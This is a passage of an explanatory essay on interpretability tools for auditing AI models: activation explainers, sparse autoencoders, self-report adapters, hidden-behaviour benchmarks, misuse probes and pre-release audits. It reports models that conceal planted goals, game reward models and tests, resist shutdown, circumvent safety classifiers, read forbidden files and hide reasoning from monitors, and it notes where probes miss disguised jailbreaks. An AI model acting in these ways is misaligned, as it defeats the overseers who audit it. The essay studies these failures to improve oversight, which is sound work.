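Agents that could search only the first-stage text often searched for "reward model" or something similar and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. An NLA didn't help them further and was almost a distraction. Agents that could search the data from every stage did worse, because they expected misalignment to come from the later stages and mostly searched there. The NLA did raise these agents' win rate.

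NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found. They mainly helped agents connect a habit they had already seen to its cause, as with the Russian answers.

### Asking an activation a question

An NLA describes an activation without being asked a question, whereas an activation oracle answers an investigator's plain-language questions about it. To train an oracle, researchers need activations whose content they know. In one dataset, for example, a user asks a chatbot to construct a logical paradox about quantum mechanics in its next response. The researchers record activations from the conversation and ask how the assistant engages the user. They know from the user's request that the right answer should mention paradoxes and quantum mechanics. The oracle learns from many such question-answer pairs. Researchers first train some oracles to reproduce the text that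 came just before the recorded token, a task that needs no labels.

Oracles fall between labelled and unsupervised methods. They are trained on questions with known answers, but investigators can then ask them about a concept that was in none of the examples. Someone must already have thought of evaluation to ask a question like "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?", but not to make an open request to describe the activation.

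Oracles' answers are not very dependable yet. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question could shift the scores by 10 percent. Asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a confident but made-up explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers found such fabrications harder to spot than an NLA's. They warn that their simple training recipe probably made both problems worse.

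### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

A tool that finds one planted goal might just happen to suit that goal, so Sheshadri and colleagues built a benchmark of 56 models by training each of 14 behaviours into a Llama model in four ways. The behaviours include flattery, secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests and opposition to AI regulation.

Half of the models learned from 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. The other models learned from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods. The gentler one showed the model good answers to questions that had previously led to a confession. The harsher one also penalised the confessions.

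The investigating agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each target with each tool.

Three of the tools can get a model to write something it wouldn't in an ordinary chat. With text completion, the model continues raw text. With user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's answer. In the "assisted" versions, a second language model generates a varied set of prompts for the tool and returns all the results.

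| Tool, in addition to chat | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Text completion, assisted | 58.0 |
| User sampling, assisted | 53.2 |
| Prefilling, assisted | 51.6 |
| Any of these three, unassisted | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Conversations from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

Only black-box methods raised success above 50 percent. SAEs helped little on any type of model. Activation oracles did better, beating chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The honesty vector made results worse because steered models often falsely admitted to misbehaviour.

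Most of the successes behind the 58.0 percent, though, came from models trained on documents, which make up half of the 56. On these, assisted text completion succeeded 86.6 percent of the time after the gentler training against confessing and 82.6 percent after the harsher one. It must therefore have averaged only about 31 percent on the models trained on conversations, no better than chat alone did overall. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour will tend to write more such documents when it continues raw text. If a model developed a goal because training rewarded it, there might be no documents to reproduce.

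No tool helped much on the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and received the harsher training. The best tool raised the success rate by 2.1 percentage points over chat alone, and 9 of the 12 tools lowered it. Internal tools helped somewhat on the easiest group of models, raising the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average.

Averages are a poor guide because results vary widely between behaviours. With chat alone, the agent identified one model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With an SAE, it found latents about regulation and criticism of government, asked about them, and succeeded in 8 runs. But it succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle and in 15 with assisted prefilling. Another model gave only positive feedback when the user was from Anthropic. No internal tool helped the agent find this behaviour, but with assisted user sampling it succeeded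 in 15 of 16 runs, because the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

### Evidence that an agent doesn't use

Some tools produced useful evidence that the agent failed to turn into a right answer, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. The gap arose partly because the agent neglected its tools. In two-thirds of the runs where it had the unassisted text-completion tool, the agent never used it. Its prefilling was often pointless because it made the model begin with words the model would probably have written anyway.

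A tool can also distract agents from a better method. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of those with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Agents with the summaries found a tendency to defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but they found a concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone.

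Even a relevant clue may not suggest the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The SAE had a closely related latent, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and didn't check for this kind of cheating. Agents also misread black-box evidence, such as when summaries described a model that grew steadily more enthusiastic over a conversation and agents took this for sycophancy.

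This complicates the idea that naming a discovered concept is much easier than thinking of it beforehand. A grader is easy to recognise in passages that all contain graders, but a behaviour is harder to identify when the latent shows only the subject in which it occurs. The small benefit from SAEs is therefore partly due to the agent's limited ability. A more capable agent would probably make better use of such clues, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap may narrow as agents improve.

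### Training models to report on themselves

Researchers can try to make a model describe its own behaviour instead of interpreting its activations. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one Llama model into hundreds of versions, each with a known behaviour. For example, one mentions tidal pools whatever the subject, and another downplays fire risks. They then trained a single add-on, the adapter, that makes each version describe its behaviour when asked, and attached it to models it had never been trained with.

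On AuditBench, an agent with this adapter succeeded 59 percent of the time. The researchers report 53 percent for the next-best method and 44 percent for the best one that uses model internals. But Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0 percent for text completion, a black-box method, so the adapter's lead over black-box methods may be only one point.

The adapter depends entirely on labels, but the investigators needed them only for a varied collection of other behaviours. The model could then describe a behaviour that nobody had written examples of, which the original argument seemed to rule out for a labelled method.

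The adapter was less effective at revealing the goal behind the behaviours. Shenoy and colleagues tested it on a Llama copy of the model that exploits reward models. Over 100 questions, the copy's answers described 16 of its 52 biases with the adapter and 2 without it. They never mentioned the goal of getting high scores from a reward model. The NLA helped agents find this goal but didn't significantly increase the number of biases they found. The two experiments used different models and scoring, so their results aren't directly comparable.

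The adapter may also work less well for traits a model has had all along. When a behaviour appeared only after the adapter's training, models reported it in 22 to 26 percent of answers. When the behaviour was already in the model that the adapter was trained on, the rate fell to 8 to 10 percent, still well above the rate of zero without an adapter.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found that the adapter's success was hard to predict. They tested it on eight fine-tuned Qwen models, seven with a hidden behaviour and one without. It always worked on a model that inserts French phrases into English answers, but never on one that switches to French entirely, where at least 99 percent of its reports confidently described some other behaviour.

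Their alternative trains a new adapter for each model, using the data that gave the model its behaviour. First they compute a direction:

v = mean(h on fine-tuning prompts) − mean(h on ordinary prompts)

Then they train the adapter to answer general questions about the model, such as whether anything about its responses is unusual. A term in the loss keeps the activations close to v while it answers:

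alignment term = max(0, 0.2 − cos(h, v))

Here cos(h, v) is 1 when h and v point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The term becomes zero once the similarity reaches 0.2. With this term alone, a model that has learned to answer in French may reply in French instead of mentioning French. Another term prevents this by keeping the activations near a direction that separates describing a style from using it.

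This adapter produced a correct report for 66 percent of questions on average, compared with 39 percent for the general one. Of all its reports, 29 percent described a wrong behaviour, compared with 59 percent for the general adapter. The first measure is generous because a question counts as correct if any of five answers is right. If each answer independently had only a 20 percent chance of being right, 67 percent of questions would still count as correct.

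Like a steering vector, the vector v is a difference between two groups of examples, but sorting the examples requires knowing only which dataset they came from. So the method can be built without a concept in mind. The comparison with the general adapter is uneven, though, because the general adapter never gets the fine-tuning data. A person with that data could often just read it. In the French case, 150 of the 500 training answers were in French.

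Self-reports add more when a model learns something its data don't contain. One of the models was trained only on false answers to trivia questions and became dishonest more widely. With the new adapter, 420 of its 500 reports described a general tendency to give false information, according to a language model judge. The general adapter produced no such reports. Independent raters accepted only about 30 percent of the reports that the judge had called general, so the true number may be much lower than 420.

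### When a model gives misleading explanations

All of these self-reports depend on the model describing itself correctly when suitably prompted or trained. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) asked whether tools that use model internals become more valuable when the model doesn't do this. They fine-tuned 720 small Gemma models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each model learned a rule that used one to four of the ten. Some also learned to explain the rule correctly, some learned to explain a different rule, and the rest learned no explanation.

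An agent received ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. In some conditions it also got the model's explanation or the output of one internal tool. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Extra information | No explanation trained | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
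| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Ordinary gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE latents | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |

Asking models was as good as any internal tool when they explained themselves truthfully, and gradient methods helped a little when they didn't. A gradient measures how much the model's answer would change if some part of the input changed slightly, and relevance patching refines this measurement. Neither requires concept labels or a trained dictionary. SAEs brought no reliable benefit.

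Zhong and colleagues investigated why. Gradients measured whether the model used a piece of information in its decision, while most of the other tools mainly showed which information was present. For example, if a car is red, a latent for red may be active whether or not colour affects the model's decision. Signals from the SAE were no better than chance at identifying which of the ten items the rule used. An AI research agent then spent about 25 hours and $600 trying 78 variations, and improved on relevance patching by only 1 to 2 points.

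The experiment separates the effect of internal evidence from that of better questioning more cleanly than AuditBench does. But every piece of information already had a name in the prompt, so the agent had no unfamiliar concept to discover. The agent also couldn't choose which decisions to see. A real investigator without internal access could change one item at a time and see how the answer changed, as Claude did when it renamed the inputs of Gemma's misread function.

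### Reading the model's reasoning

Investigators can sometimes find the cause of a model's behaviour by reading its written reasoning. Palisade Research, which studies risky behaviour in AI systems, had reported that some models resist being shut down while they work on a task. One possible explanation was self-preservation. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a brief investigation by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The researchers read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and concluded that it resisted shutdown in order to finish what it treated as its main task. When they changed the prompt to make clear that allowing shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared.

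Nobody had planted this behaviour, and the team found a likely cause without probes or autoencoders. The changed prompt is better evidence than the written reasoning, which can leave out what drives an answer. The result might not hold for every model. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4. Resistance differed substantially between models, and it also depended on how strong and clear the instruction to allow shutdown was. The models were less likely to obey that instruction when it was in the system prompt, even though developers usually put their most important instructions there.

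### Who is ignorant in an auditing game

Auditing games are easier than real audits in some ways, partly because investigators usually know that there is something to find. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's audit process on five models, two of which were harmless. A person working with an auditing agent identified the three saboteurs and flagged neither of the harmless models. But the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they were doing.

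Some planted flaws are also easy to find because the model's responses mention them. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), agents without internal tools did better on models whose responses more readily mentioned the planted bias (correlation 0.79). A high score for chat may therefore partly reflect how readily the model's responses reveal the flaw. Planted flaws may also favour internal tools. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, which may make the model easier to audit than one whose problems developed gradually.

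Nearly all of these games have a more basic limitation, which is that whoever planted the flaw already had a name for it. It is as if the heating engineer, who knows about carbon monoxide, loosened a pipe to see whether the family, who don't, could find the leak. The games test whether an auditor can find something that other researchers already understand.

That is still worth testing, because the original argument relied on cases like this, where the answer is a familiar concept that nobody had suspected. But it leaves another easy approach untested, which is to have a language model write a long list of dangers and give the agent a labelled probe for each. Flattery, false citations and secret loyalties would all be on that list. None of AuditBench's 13 conditions included such probes, so the benchmark can't show whether unsupervised tools would find anything the list missed.

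The scoring makes it even harder to learn about concepts that the whole field lacks, because a grader compares each guess with a description that someone wrote in advance. If an agent reported a real problem that nobody had planted, AuditBench would count it as wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have such problems, left over from the original Llama, and that these complicate the scoring.

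Researchers could get closer to the real problem by fine-tuning a model on unusual data without knowing what it will learn, so nobody would need to name the flaw beforehand. Investigators with and without access to the model's internals would then each predict how it behaves in new situations, and the researchers would score the predictions. Discovering an unnamed concept could improve an investigator's score, but only if the concept affected behaviour in one of the situations tested.

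## Which safety uses need discovery

A company that wants to block requests for help with cyberattacks knows what to look for and can pay experts to label examples. When the same company is about to release a new model, it may not know what could be wrong with it. The table compares these and other safety uses of interpretability.

| Use | Is the concept known beforehand? | Can people get labels? | Cost of missing an unnamed concept |
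|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering misuse | Yes | Yes, from experts | Usually low: a new kind of misuse gets through until someone notices |
| Detecting lies | Yes | Only for lies they can confirm another way | Moderate: they may catch the lie but not the goal behind it |
| Suppressing test awareness | Yes | Partly | High: safety tests look better than they should |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | Yes | Yes, from documents on the subject | Usually low: most failures involve known subjects |
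| Explaining an odd behaviour | The behaviour is, but its cause may not be | For the behaviour only | Varies: the developer may fix a symptom and leave the cause |
| Auditing before release | Partly | For dangers already on the list | Potentially very high |
| Showing that a model has no hidden goal | No | No | Total: one missed goal makes the claim false |

### Filtering misuse

Labelled probes already detect cyberattack requests in Gemini. Google DeepMind added them using findings from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). Cybersecurity experts chose and labelled many of the paper's examples, including harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how hackers exploited a software flaw in the 2017 Equifax breach. The probe uses activations that Gemini computes anyway, so it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having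 a language model judge each request.

The simplest probe, which averages a linear score over all the tokens, missed 99 percent of attacks placed in very long prompts because a few harmful tokens barely change the average. For example, if 50 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt belong to the harmful request and score 10 each, while the rest score −1, the average is about −0.9994, compared with −1 if every token were harmless. The researchers instead took a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and kept the highest, which would be 10 in this example. Their probe missed 3 percent of the attacks in long prompts.

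The improved probe was worse at detecting unfamiliar disguises, missing 42 percent of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story, compared with 2.4 percent of those that used publicly known jailbreaks. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21 percent of the rewritten requests when asked to judge them. These figures look much worse than the near-perfect AUROC that the company's researchers had reported for harmful requests, partly because a deployed filter needs a strict threshold. Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and blocking innocent users is a serious problem.

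The rewritten attacks are unforeseen examples of a named concept. Anyone who read the story and the model's answer would recognise help with a cyberattack, so the developer needs more varied examples or a second check, not a new concept. In one test, the probe classified the clear cases and passed about 8 percent of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, although the margins of error were wide.

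Anthropic uses a similar arrangement. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system that screens conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe checks every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines the probe's score with that of a separate language model. The two seem to pick up different signs of an attack, so together they are harder to fool. In a trial, the system flagged 0.05 percent of real traffic, compared with 0.38 percent for the previous generation. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on it without finding a single jailbreak that produced fully detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. According to Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system adds about 1 percent to computing costs.

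By September 2026, Anthropic was also using two stages to block cyberattack requests to Claude Fable 5.1. According to the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, most flagged requests go to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so a false alarm often means a weaker answer instead of a refusal.

None of these filters depends on an unsupervised method. If users find a kind of misuse that nobody listed, the company can label examples of it and retrain the probe. Waiting for new kinds of misuse to appear is a poor plan for weapons, because even one success may be too many, but a weapons expert is probably a better source of new categories than a dictionary of latents.

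### Lies, test awareness and dangerous knowledge

An unsupervised method might help someone notice that a lie-detection probe has learned a confound such as obedience, but the remedy is still a better set of labelled examples.

Two short sentences were enough to make a useful steering vector for test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Opus 4.6 and included tests of deception, sycophancy and biology knowledge. The remaining danger is that a model changes its behaviour because of a related concept that the vector doesn't cover.

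A case from the Mythos 5.1 card shows how this might happen. In a simulation, the model spent months talking to a user who had become heavily dependent on it. It behaved well, declining to make major decisions for the user and suggesting a therapist. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, but at several points a natural language autoencoder (NLA) described the conversation as an exercise that a reward model would score. A vector that represents "this is fictional" may not suppress "this will be scored". But once an investigator has noticed the second idea, she can easily write a pair of sentences for it.

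Removing dangerous knowledge from a model, which researchers call unlearning, starts from a known subject. For example, a developer who wants a model to forget how to make a nerve agent can collect documents about nerve agents. Google DeepMind mentions poor results from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on this task. One likely difficulty is that a latent may cover only some forms of the knowledge. Deleting the "living room" latent that was inactive on the French phrase, for instance, would have left the French version untouched.

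Deleting documents or latents may also leave the model enough ordinary chemistry to work out what was removed. Experts can look for such gaps by asking about the subject indirectly and in other languages. They would recognise a dangerous answer, so the problem here too is mostly unforeseen instances of a known danger.

### Explaining an odd behaviour

An odd behaviour is different because people can describe what the model does without knowing why. Sharkey and colleagues give an example of a cause that would have been hard to guess. Some image models learned to recognise fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Few people would think to label fingers in a study of fish, even though fingers are a familiar concept.

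In the other example, a small language model learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2. The model used a Fourier transform, representing the numbers as waves and combining those. Researchers understood this method only after examining the model's internal computations. A probe for carrying, which people might expect the model to do because they do it themselves, would presumably have failed, and its failure would not have pointed to waves.

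Discovery is also relatively safe here because investigators can often test a lead easily. If an NLA suggests that one phrase caused an odd answer, they can remove the phrase and run the model again. Black-box investigations like those of Karvonen and colleagues rely on such edits and take little effort, so it makes sense to try them first. They work less well when the cause lies in the training data, because editing a prompt can show what triggers the behaviour but not where it came from.

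A developer who fixes only the symptom may leave the cause in place. When Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, Anthropic could have trained the model on more examples of English answers. That might have stopped the Russian replies while leaving the mismatched translations in the training data and the model's tendency to infer users' native languages from weak clues.

### Auditing before release

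Before a release, investigators don't have a particular behaviour to explain. They can test for the dangers they know about, but they also want to know whether they have missed any. Anthropic's system cards from 2026 show how internal tools help them check.

For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way up and used gradients to find latents that influenced the model's actions. *White-Box Interpretability*, from an unofficial summary of the model's card, lists the names of some of these latents, including "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". *Section 4a*, from the same summary, reports that internal signs of rule-breaking and concealment were regularly present when the model did something it shouldn't, even if its written reasoning gave no hint of them. Anthropic found no coherent misaligned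 goals, but did not consider the remaining risks negligible.

Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5, released in June, sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task, and that its activations indicated awareness of breaking the rules. This finding helps in judging how serious the behaviour is, because a model that deletes a file by accident needs a different remedy from one that represents the deletion as forbidden and goes ahead. But it didn't require unsupervised discovery, since the investigators already knew about the behaviour and were looking for a named concept.

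The September audit of Mythos 5.1 was closer to open-ended discovery. A Claude-based agent read transcripts using an NLA and looked for places where the model's activations differed from what it had written. Claude then sorted the findings into ten patterns for people to review. Several of these patterns would be on almost any list of things to check for, such as recognizing a test without saying so and knowing that a statement is invented.

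Other patterns are less obvious. In one, the model took an important step the user hadn't requested, while its activations represented the user as having approved it. In another, the model reasoned at length about whether to do something harmful, although the NLA's explanations suggested it had already decided. Someone might have thought of these patterns beforehand, but they are more specific than "deception" or "disobedience", and each suggests a different fix.

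Anthropic did not consider any of the ten patterns a sign of significant misalignment. That is only moderately reassuring, because the agent read transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of the model. The NLA needed no concept labels, but people chose its inputs based on existing concerns. A hidden goal that had not yet led to suspicious behaviour would probably have been absent from the sample.

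A random sample of ordinary transcripts would test for such goals better, but it would take a lot of compute and reading. Anthropic says that an NLA generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it explains. At 300 tokens each, explaining every activation in one 10,000-token transcript would take 3 million tokens, which someone would then have to read.

Claude models also did much of the work in this audit, including investigating and sorting. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a similar worry about an earlier assessment, that evaluators from one model family may agree because they share assumptions. If Claude finds some way of thinking unremarkable, a Claude investigator may not report it. Using another company's model for part of the review would be a simple precaution.

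Some of the most concrete findings about Mythos 5.1 came from watching what it did. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use caught rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers. An outside tester saw it exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. But such monitoring may become less dependable. Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing secret tasks without detection. If later models are even better at this, audits will have to rely more on evidence that the model can't edit as easily.

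### Showing that a model has no hidden goal

An audit can succeed by finding a single problem. Showing that a model has no hidden goal is harder, because investigators have to rule out goals they haven't imagined. *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper from Anthropic, describes a hoped-for way to do this, called enumerative safety. If researchers could list every feature in a model, the basic units of what it represents, they could check that none plays a dangerous role. They might get this list by going through the neurons if there were no superposition, but with it they first have to recover the features from overlapping directions.

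Proving that a model has no dangerous features is the only use that needs complete discovery. Even a list of 99 percent of the features is not proof, because a dangerous one could be among the rest. An auditor who finds half of the features has a fair chance of noticing something important, and a few features may be enough to explain an odd answer.

An incomplete search can still provide evidence. Suppose investigators begin with a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden goal, and use a method that finds 99 percent of such goals and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.1 percent:

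(0.1 × 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9) ≈ 0.001

If the method finds only 10 percent of such goals, the same calculation gives about 9 percent, so they learn very little from the search. Current SAEs may be closer to this second case, since they recovered few of the rarer directions in the synthetic tests by Korznikov and colleagues.

Even a complete list of features would not rule out dangerous behavior, because the danger can lie in how features interact. A model could have individually harmless features for an absent supervisor, a log file and deletion, and still have learned to delete logs whenever the supervisor is away. A million features form about 500 billion pairs, and a plan may involve more than two features.

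Google DeepMind gives several reasons to think that a nearly complete account of a large model is far off:

- Dictionaries don't rebuild activations exactly, and the remaining error shows no sign of disappearing. Something important could be in the part they leave out.
- A feature may be spread across several layers, so a dictionary for one layer can't fully separate it.
- When researchers switch off one part of a model, other parts may compensate, which makes it hard to tell what the first part was doing.
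- Models increasingly work in many steps and use outside tools, so an account of a single step explains less of their behaviour.

Developers could instead build models that are easier to interpret from the start. The DeepMind team sees some progress on this, but no sign that the approach will become cheap enough for the most capable models. The team doesn't rule out eventual success.

NLAs don't solve the problem, because they describe one activation at a time and don't list everything the model could represent. When Anthropic reports that it found no coherent misaligned goal, how much that reassures anyone should depend on how good the search was at finding such goals.

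### A test for whether discovery pays

Outside of proofs, a developer can ask whether an unsupervised search is worth its cost. A simple test is whether

p × q × L > C

Here p is the chance that the model has a serious problem outside the list of named dangers, and q is the chance that this method would find such a problem and methods that take less work would not. L is the loss that finding it would prevent, and C is the work of sifting through the leads, including the false ones.

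If p = 0.1 and q = 0.05 (both invented values), their product is 0.005, so the search pays only if its cost, C, is below 0.5 percent of the loss, L. If the search produces 1,000 leads and each takes a $100-an-hour specialist one hour, C is $100,000. L would then have to exceed $20 million, which is plausible for a model with millions of users but unlikely for a small internal tool.

People who favour discovery tend to think p is large, because nobody chose what the model learned, and that L is enormous if a hidden goal could lead to catastrophe. The pragmatists doubt that p is so large, since they expect most important dangers to be on the list. They also dispute q, because reading transcripts and changing prompts can reveal a lot of unexpected behaviour. They have reason to expect a high C, because SAEs have given them false or unhelpful leads.

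The only evidence about q comes from planted flaws. In the game with the model that exploits reward models, an NLA raised the agents' win rate by roughly 10 percentage points. That suggests a q of around 0.1, but the researchers already knew which layer to read. In AuditBench, the best black-box tools did better than the internal ones, which suggests a much lower q. Nobody has measured p, and auditing games can't be used to measure it because their designers make sure there is a problem to find.

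The formula leaves out Marks's main reason for valuing interpretability, which is to deal with dangers we can name but lack the data to isolate. A method that fails the test as a way to find unnamed concepts might still be worth building for those dangers.

The test is also too easy to pass when L is very large. If the loss is human extinction, almost any search passes, even one with hardly any chance of success. A developer should therefore compare the search with other uses of the same money. If $100,000 would pay for probes that cover 20 more named dangers and prevent a larger expected loss than the search would, she should buy the probes first.

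Which uses need discovery will also change over time. Once someone has found a new danger, checking the next model for it takes little work. The case for open-ended search is therefore strongest when a developer changes its training methods in a way that could produce unfamiliar problems, and weaker for a small update to a closely studied model.

### From a discovery to a monitor

Many researchers on both sides now accept a sequence in which unsupervised and labelled methods do different jobs:

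1. Discover a candidate concept with an unsupervised method, or by reading transcripts.
2. Name it, and test whether the name is right.
3. Build a dataset of examples with and without the concept, keeping everything else as similar as possible.
4. Train a probe on the dataset and use it to monitor the model.

The DeepMind team recommends much the same division of labour, and Peng and colleagues describe a version of it for headlines.

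One reason to switch methods after the discovery is to save compute. Anthropic considers NLAs impractical for large-scale monitoring during training. A linear probe needs one multiplication for each number in the activation, or 12,288 per token for a model the size of GPT-3, which is negligible compared with the compute needed to run the model.

The third step is often the hardest. Suppose a developer wants to monitor for cases where Mythos 5.1 represents a user as having approved something. She could train a probe on transcripts labeled by what the NLA wrote about them, but the probe would also learn the NLA's mistakes. It would be better to write pairs of conversations, one in which the user clearly approves a step and one in which the user clearly withholds approval, and train the probe on those. She could then compare its output with a record of what users actually approved, and read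 the cases where the two disagree.

A developer can sometimes start monitoring before she has a dataset, as Anthropic did with SAE latents during the training of Mythos Preview. A labelled dataset becomes more valuable when the next model arrives. The new model's activations are different, so the old probe and dictionary may no longer work, but the developer can run the same examples through the new model and train a new probe.
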